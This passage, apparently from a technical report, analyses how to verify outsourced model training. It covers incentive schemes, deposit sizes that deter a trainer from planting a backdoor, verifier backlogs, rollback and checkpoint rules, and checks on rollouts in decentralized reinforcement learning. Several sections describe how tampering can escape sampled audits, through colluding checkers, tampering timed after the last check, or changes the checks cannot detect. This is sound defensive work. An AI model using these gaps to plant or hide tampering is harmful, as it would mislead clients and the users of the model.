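The best-known remedy is to plant errors for checkers to find. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2019) describes TrueBit, which forces a wrong answer in about one task in 1,000 and pays a jackpot to checkers who report it. To make checking worthwhile, the jackpot must be at least 1,000 times the cost of checking one task. That is $1,000 for a task that costs $1 to check, but $100 million for a training run that costs $100,000 to repeat. The largest jackpot the system can afford therefore limits the size of the tasks it can handle.

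*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing the jackpots with proof that each participant did the work. Everyone who solves the task submits the root of a hash tree over the state at every step, mixed with their own secret, and opens one random entry. This prevents participants from copying each other's results. But every participant has to run the whole job, so the mechanism doesn't reduce the computation needed for checking.

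A system can also make random checks compulsory. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) finds that this can keep a rational operator honest, but the checkers need a reason to do the checks properly, which brings back the original problem.

In training, a planted error would also damage the model, because later steps build on it. Zhao and colleagues plant harmless deviations instead. They divide the run into stages and give each stage three possible random seeds, all of which produce valid training. One seed is normal, and the other two mark the stage as a "flag" of type 1 or type 2. The trainer secretly uses a flag seed for some stages, say 20%, and commits to the list. A checker replays a stage with the normal seed and, if the result doesn't match, tries one of the flag seeds to find out which type of flag it is. The checker earns a reward for every flag it identifies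 and is penalized for a wrong report. Having two types stops a checker from reporting "flag" whenever the first replay fails.

If replaying a stage costs $1 and a flag pays $11, an honest checker earns $2.20 per stage on average and keeps about $1 after costs. One who reports "normal" every time loses $4.40 per stage, because the penalty for missing a flag is twice the reward. The incentive to check no longer depends on how often trainers cheat, but it has limits:

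- Most checkers have to be honest, because the system decides who is right by comparing their reports.
- Cheating must stay rare. With the figures above, the proof holds only if fewer than about 3.3% of trainers cheat.
- Rewards must be generous. The paper puts the minimum reward per flag at 1.75 times the cost of checking a stage, but its own formula gives that value only if nearly 80% of stages are flags. At 20%, the minimum is 5.5 times the cost.
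- Some tampering escapes. A trainer can declare a false stage to be a flag and has a 50% chance of getting away with it when five honest checkers replay it. If two of the five collude with the trainer, this chance rises to 87.5%.

Zhao and colleagues tested the scheme only on small image classifiers.

### How large a deposit has to be

Trainers need an incentive too. In OVIG, the client sets the payment aside and the trainer puts down a deposit. If every sampled interval passes, the trainer receives the payment and gets its deposit back. If any interval fails, the trainer gets no payment and loses some or all of the deposit, which must at least cover the committee's fee.

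Su and colleagues compare what an honest and a dishonest trainer can expect to earn. Let R be the payment, L the penalty, d the chance that the audit detects the cheating, and f the chance that it wrongly rejects honest work. Honest training costs C and the dishonest version C′. V is any private benefit the trainer gets if the tampered model passes, such as the use of a backdoor. The expected earnings are

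honest: (1 − f)R − C − fL

dishonest: (1 − d)(R + V) − C′ − dL

Honesty pays better when

(d − f)(R + L) > (C − C′) + (1 − d)V

If there is no private benefit and the trainer loses its whole deposit D, this becomes

(d − f)(R + D) > gain from cheating

Suppose a trainer is paid $100,000 and could gain $20,000 by cheating, with a 10% chance of being caught, while honest work has a 0.5% chance of being wrongly rejected. The payment plus the deposit (R + D) has to exceed 20,000/0.095, or about $210,500, so the deposit must be more than about $110,500. If honest training costs $80,000 and cheating costs $60,000, an honest trainer and a cheating one both expect to earn about $18,900 with that deposit, and the honest trainer expects to earn more than the cheating one with any larger deposit.

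If d is no larger than f, no deposit works, because an honest trainer would lose its deposit at least as often as a cheat. This can easily happen when cheating is hard to detect. The roughly 10% chance of false rejection calculated earlier for an audit of 25 intervals would be about equal to the 10% chance of detection in this example.

Su and colleagues also calculate deposits for fine-tuning part of Qwen3-4B over a million steps, in intervals of 2,000 steps:

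| Share of intervals checked | Committee's cost | Required deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.24 | $2,436 |
| 5% | $6.20 | $493 |
| 10% | $12.40 | $256 |
| 15% | $18.60 | $181 |

Checking more intervals costs a few dollars and reduces the deposit by thousands. However, the published deposits don't follow from the paper's condition. Each equals $24.34 divided by the share of intervals checked, plus the committee's cost. This formula omits the payment a cheat forfeits, which would lower the deposit, and the 0.5% chance of false rejection, which alone would double the deposit for a 1% check to about $4,870. The $24.34 total also allows for almost no private benefit.

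### When the trainer wants the backdoor

A private benefit raises the required deposit far more than saved computing costs do. If a backdoor is worth $1 million to the trainer in the earlier example, the right-hand side of the condition grows by (1 − 0.1) × $1 million. The deposit must then exceed (20,000 + 900,000)/0.095 − 100,000, or about $9.6 million.

| Chance of detection | Deposit needed without a private benefit | Deposit needed if a backdoor is worth $1 million |
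|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | No deposit is enough | No deposit is enough |
| 1% | $3.9 million | $202 million |
| 10% | $110,500 | $9.6 million |
| 50% | None | $950,500 |
| 99% | None | None |

Where the table lists "none", the risk of losing the payment is enough to deter the trainer. The low chances of detection matter most for backdoors, which may need only one tampered step.

Deposits this large also drive away honest trainers. With a 0.5% chance of false rejection, an honest trainer who deposits $9.6 million loses about $48,000 per job on average. The trainer in the example earns $20,000 from the job before subtracting that loss.

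A client can also use the condition to work out which attackers a given deposit deters. With a 10% chance of detection, a deposit of $1 million deters only trainers who value the backdoor at less than about $94,000. An intelligence service that wants access to a widely used model may value the backdoor at many times that amount and accept the risk of losing the deposit. Such an attacker is still rational in the sense that Su and colleagues assume. With a 99% chance of detection, the same deposit would deter anyone who values the backdoor at less than about $106 million. If the attack needs only one step, reaching that chance of detection requires replaying 99% of the run.

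## Handling backlog, rollback and final acceptance

A verifier that replays only a small share of a run can still fall behind the trainer. Its verdicts then arrive later and later, so the trainer has built more on each bad step by the time the verifier reports it.

### When replays outpace the verifier

Let a training step take c seconds and a replay v seconds, and let m verifier machines share the replays. At a check probability p, each training step creates pv seconds of replay work on average. In the same c seconds, the machines can do mc seconds of work, so the share of time they are busy is

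load = pv/(mc)

Suppose a step takes 0.4 seconds, a replay takes 30 seconds and the verifier has one machine. Checking 1% of steps creates an average of 0.3 seconds of work per step, which keeps the machine 75% busy. At 2% the load is 150%, and the backlog grows for as long as training continues. A run of 100,000 steps lasts 40,000 seconds (11.1 hours), but replaying 2,000 of them takes 60,000 seconds. About 667 replays are therefore still waiting when training ends, and the last verdict comes about 5.6 hours later. If each waiting replay needs a saved state of 28 gigabytes, they take up nearly 19 terabytes in total.

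Queues form even below full load, because random selection sometimes picks several steps close together. For one machine and replays of equal length, queueing theory gives an average wait of about

wait = load × v / (2 × (1 − load))

At a load of 75% this is 45 seconds, so the average verdict takes 75 seconds. At 90% the wait triples to 135 seconds.

Extra machines clear a backlog quickly because the commitments make replays independent. Ten machines would finish the remaining 5.6 hours of work in 33 minutes. The verifier can also pause training until the queue shrinks, but this brings back some of the delay that deferral was meant to avoid. The verifier should never drop waiting checks, because if the replays run in a TEE on the trainer's own server, the trainer could slow them down to cause a backlog and escape some checks.

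### How far tampering gets before a verdict

Suppose the trainer tampers with every step from some point on. The first selected step is the j-th tampered one with probability (1 − p)^(j−1) × p, which gives an average of 1/p, or 100 steps at p = 1%. Training then continues until the verdict arrives, so the average exposure is

exposure = 1/p + latency/c steps

| Check probability | Load | Steps until first selection | Average latency | Exposure |
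|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 38% | 200 | 39 s | 298 steps |
| 0.8% | 60% | 125 | 53 s | 256 steps |
| 1% | 75% | 100 | 75 s | 288 steps |
| 1.2% | 90% | 83 | 165 s | 496 steps |
| 2% | 150% | 50 | 2.8 hours, if tampering starts halfway through | about 25,000 steps |

With one machine, checking more than about 0.8% of steps lets continuous tampering run longer, because the added wait for checks to finish outweighs the benefit of selecting a tampered step sooner. Lowering the checking rate p is a poor remedy, since it also reduces the chance of catching a trainer who tampers with only a few steps. At a 1% checking rate, a second machine would cut the exposure to about 180 steps.

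These are averages. At p = 1%, there is a 5% chance that the first 298 tampered steps all escape selection.

### What a rollback can undo

In a rollback, the trainer loads an earlier state and repeats the steps after it. This repairs the run itself, but by the time of the verdict the damage may have spread further:

| What happened before the verdict | Does a rollback undo it? | What else is necessary |
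|---|---|---|
| Later steps built on the bad state | Yes | Nothing, apart from the repeated computing |
| Someone started another run from a bad checkpoint | No | A rollback of that run too |
| Other models trained on the model's outputs | No | Retraining those models without the outputs |
| People acted on the model's answers | No | Correcting each decision separately |
| Someone published the parameters | No | A warning to users, who may keep their copies |

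An exposure of 288 steps wastes less than two minutes of computing if the model stays inside the training system. Faster verdicts limit this waste, but they don't reliably prevent the losses that follow when a file leaves the system, because a file can leave in seconds.

### How long to keep evidence and checkpoints

The trainer has to keep the evidence for a selected step until the verdict is final and any dispute about it is resolved. In an offline audit, it has to keep the evidence for every step at least until the verifier has drawn the sample.

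Checkpoints need a separate rule, because the trainer must still have a state from before the bad step when the verdict arrives. If it saves a checkpoint every T seconds and a verdict takes at most L seconds, it needs the latest

⌈L/T⌉ + 1 checkpoints

With hourly checkpoints and a latency of up to 5.6 hours, that means seven.

If the delay before a fault is detected has no upper limit, any fixed number of checkpoints can turn out to be too small. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, calculated this risk for a supercomputer that keeps three checkpoints. Faults occur every 8.8 hours on average and are detected after an average of 17.5 minutes. If saving a checkpoint takes ten minutes, the most efficient interval between checkpoints is about 100 minutes, and a job with ten days of work then has a 1 in 2,617 chance of losing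 its last good checkpoint.

Making saves ten times faster reduces the most efficient interval between checkpoints to less than 35 minutes but raises the risk to about one half, because three checkpoints now cover less than two hours. Saving every 111 minutes would lower the risk to 1 in 10,000 but would waste 15% of the machine's time, up from just under 10%. Aupy and colleagues suggest studying another remedy, keeping some older checkpoints instead of only the newest ones.

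### Finding a good state to return to

If the replay of step 5,000 fails, the verifier knows that this step is bad, but not whether the state before it was good. If a random sample of the earlier steps has passed, widespread tampering is unlikely, but there could still be a single bad step near the start, and every later checkpoint would contain its effects.

For random faults, Aupy and colleagues suggest a binary search through the checkpoints. The system tests the middle checkpoint and uses the result to choose which half to search next, so 64 checkpoints need only six tests. Each test must show whether a state is good. Replaying one step can't show this, because a correctly computed step passes even if it starts from a false state. The verifier would need to compare the state with the corresponding state from an honest re-run.

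To be certain, the verifier can either prove that a later checkpoint is good or go back to a state that needs no proof, such as the published base model:

- Replaying all 4,999 earlier steps takes about 42 machine-hours, or 25 minutes on 100 machines. If one of these steps turns out to be bad, the run has to go back further still.
- Repeating the steps from the base model takes 33 minutes of training.

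Replaying every step of the run so far takes as long as starting again if the verifier has 75 machines, because each replay takes 75 times as long as a training step. With fewer machines, starting again is faster, however far the run has got. The new run also needs checking, and if the failure came from tampering, the client will probably want a different trainer.

Verification can take less computation when faults are accidental. In large runs, several GPUs usually hold the same part of the model and process different data. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) periodically gives such GPUs identical inputs and compares hashes of their outputs. If most hashes agree, a GPU whose hash differs is probably faulty. After a failure, the system restarts from the newest checkpoint if these tests have verified it, and otherwise from the latest verified one. For a model with 50 layers, Wang estimates that testing one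 layer with three inputs every 20 steps adds 0.3% overhead.

A majority vote can't detect a fault that affects all the copies. Wang also states that the method doesn't guarantee agreement when participants behave arbitrarily. A cloud provider that controls every copy could make them all agree on a false result.

The loss curve cannot replace such tests. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that hardware faults can move the parameters away from their correct values while the training loss stays about the same.

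### What a restart costs

A restart discards the work done since the last good state, and it takes time to find the cause, replace any faulty hardware and reload the model. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), checkpoints often consist of terabytes of data on a remote file system. Reading 5 terabytes at 10 gigabytes per second takes more than eight minutes.

Finding the cause can take much longer. Wang cites a study in which engineers needed more than half an hour on average to locate a faulty machine by hand, and sometimes days. For a job on 12,288 GPUs, half an hour of waiting wastes 6,144 GPU-hours.

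### How often to save if faults are random

A processor can return a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google expected such events to affect training "every week or two" at the scale of its first Gemini models (*Gemini*, 2023). Its engineers replayed computations deterministically to find the faulty hardware. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao cite six incidents in a 54-day run at Meta, an average of one every nine days (*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, 2026).

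Suppose such faults strike at random with rate λ. At the end of each interval of T seconds, the system spends V seconds checking its state and, if the check passes, C seconds saving it. The check and the save together take up a share (C + V)/T of the time. A fault comes to light only at the next check, so the system loses the whole interval, and this happens λ times per second on average. If faults are rare, the total overhead is about

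overhead = (C + V)/T + λT

Setting the derivative to zero gives

−(C + V)/T² + λ = 0, so T = √((C + V)/λ)

At this interval, the two terms are equal and the overhead is 2√(λ(C + V)). If a check and a save together take 300 seconds and a fault occurs once a week (every 604,800 seconds), the best interval is √(300 × 604,800) = 13,470 seconds, or about 3.7 hours. The overhead is then 4.5%, not counting the fixed time each restart takes. With one fault every two weeks, the best interval rises to 5.3 hours and the overhead falls to about 3%.

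The formula follows from Aupy and colleagues' model with one check per checkpoint. It differs from the classic rule for crashes, √(2C/λ), because a crash is noticed immediately and loses only half an interval of work on average.

Deferring the check changes the calculation. Suppose saving takes 100 of the 300 seconds, and the check runs on another machine and returns its verdict after an hour. Training then pauses only for the save, and each fault costs an extra hour of work:

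overhead = C/T + λ(T + L)

The best interval is √(C/λ), or about 2.2 hours, which reduces the overhead to 3.2%. L doesn't appear in this formula because the delay adds the same loss to every fault, however often the system saves. Aupy and colleagues prove a similar result for faults that are detected after a random delay. The trainer still has to keep enough checkpoints to cover the delay.

Both calculations assume that a check catches every fault and takes the same amount of work for any interval. Comparing copies of the model may come close to meeting these assumptions, but a full replay takes more work as the number of steps grows, and a sampled replay can miss a fault that affects only one step.

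Quick detection can make a long rollback unnecessary. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each training on a single GPU. They monitored for suspicious updates, and repeating only the latest step repaired most of the damage they detected. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) recompute the most sensitive part of the model and monitor other parts. This lengthened training by 1.65% to 6.76% in tests on models of about a billion parameters or fewer.

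This analysis doesn't cover a trainer who chooses when to tamper. The formula assumes one fault a week, spread evenly over time, but a trainer could tamper once in every 3.7-hour interval. Every check would then fail, and the run would never get past its last good checkpoint. A trainer who wants to plant a backdoor would instead act after the last check or make a change that the check can't detect. Months without a fault are good evidence about the hardware but weak evidence about what the trainer will do next.

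The fault rate can help a verifier judge a trainer's claim that hardware caused a discrepancy. If faults are independent and average one a week, the chance of two or more on a given day is just under 1%, so a trainer who blames hardware twice in a day should have to show which machine failed. The claim could still be true, because a single defective chip could cause both faults.

### Rules for final acceptance

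Since a rollback can't recall a published model, the client should treat the model as unverified until it has met these conditions:

1. **The record is closed.** The trainer commits to the final parameters before the verifier makes its last draw. Otherwise, the final steps would be the safest ones to tamper with.
2. **The queue is empty.** Every selected step needs a verdict, and missing evidence counts as a failure. A TEE's signature, as in the system of Asvadishirehjini and colleagues, means little while checks are still waiting.
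3. **No deadline leads to automatic acceptance.** A trainer who can slow down the replays could simply wait for the deadline. If checks are late, the verifier should add machines or reject the run.
4. **The objection period has ended.** The client holds the payment and the trainer's deposit until then. On a run that lasts months, it could pay in instalments, as long as the deposit covers what it would have to recover.
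5. **Unverified parameters have stayed inside.** This includes intermediate checkpoints. Staff can test them in isolation, but nobody should use their outputs for real decisions or to train other models.
6. **The signature states what the verifier checked.** It should cover the hash of the exact parameters, the record of the run, the number of replays and the tolerance, so that a buyer can work out how much tampering could have escaped.

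At a load of 75%, waiting for the queue to empty typically takes only a few minutes after the last training step.

If a check fails, the verifier should run the replay again on another machine to rule out a fault of its own. Until the second replay finishes, it should block the release and tell the trainer not to delete anything.

### Checking data before training uses it

In reinforcement learning, a verifier can check much of the untrusted work before it affects the model. The model generates answers to problems (rollouts), a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Generating the answers takes most of the compute and needs little communication, so untrusted machines can do it.

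*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025. Volunteers' machines (workers) generated the answers, while a trusted cluster updated the parameters. A client who doesn't trust the cluster would still need the updates replayed.

#### Why these checks are fast

The main check comes from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). While a worker writes an answer, it records the largest values in the model's last layer every 32 tokens and compresses each set into 258 bytes. A validator later runs the same model over the finished text and compares the values, allowing for rounding. A worker has to produce tokens one at a time, but the validator can process them all at once, so checking is up to 100 times as fast as writing. One validator could therefore check every answer from up to 100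 similar machines, which makes a backlog much less likely than with replays that take 75 times as long as the original step.

In tests on three models, TOPLOC detected every substituted model and altered prompt and raised no false alarms. It can't detect a worker who generates the text with a model that needs less compute and then runs the correct model on that text. It also doesn't reliably distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit computation.

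INTELLECT-2 therefore added further checks, and the training cluster read only files that validators had accepted. The validators

- recomputed the TOPLOC values;
- confirmed that an answer had reached the maximum length or ended with a plausible end marker, so that workers couldn't save effort by stopping early;
- looked at how probable the chosen tokens were, which can reveal a cheaper model;
- confirmed that the worker had used its assigned problems instead of picking easy ones;
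- checked that the reported scores were within the permitted range and that the file was readable.

A worker whose file failed a check was penalized and lost its place in the network. But validators examined only a random subset of the submitted data, so false answers outside it could still reach the training cluster. Workers also ran the code that tested programming answers, and none of the published checks recalculates a score, so a dishonest worker could apparently have given a wrong answer full marks.

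#### How training hides the delay

The cluster didn't wait for answers from its newest model. It trained on answers from a model at least two steps old while the workers prepared the next batch. Jaghouar and colleagues timed the process in two runs with different target lengths for the answers:

| | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sending new parameters to the workers | 14 min | 14 min |
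| Writing and checking a full batch | 22 min | 29 min |
| Total | 36 min | 43 min |
| Two training steps | 44 min | 42 min |

Checking usually took less than a minute of the total time. Because that total was close to the length of two training steps, the cluster was seldom idle, but it trained on older data.

In preliminary tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned just as well from answers up to four steps old. If that also holds for the larger model, a delay of four 21-minute steps would leave about 40 more minutes for checking. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest delays of four or five steps for this purpose but did not test them at full scale.

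#### Cancelling a bad contribution

Later networks still check answers before letting them affect the model. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a system in which validators use a 4-byte fingerprint per token to confirm that an answer comes from the right checkpoint.

*Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) moved the check into the training step. Its network fixes the random numbers that decide which token a model picks, so two copies of the same model should nearly always pick the same one. As the cluster processes a worker's answer, it computes which tokens its own model would have picked. It trains on those tokens instead of the worker's, and pays the worker only for tokens that match. It excludes an answer if the match rate is below 90% among tokens that involve real chance.

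If the cluster rejects a group of answers that it has already processed, it processes the group again with the sign of its contribution reversed, so the two contributions to the update cancel. This rollback works within a single step because the parameters haven't changed yet.

Fanucci and El Hassani report training a 9-billion-parameter model for 158 steps with answers from 161 worker accounts. The cluster accepted answers from models up to 16 versions old, though the average lag was 2.3 versions. It spent 87% of its running time on training steps and 10% waiting for a full batch. These figures come from the network's operators, who acknowledge that a worker who deliberately stays within the limits might go undetected.

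If an answer contains suspicious tokens, the system recalculates its score only after the model update. The new score changes what the worker earns, but the old score has already affected the model's parameters.
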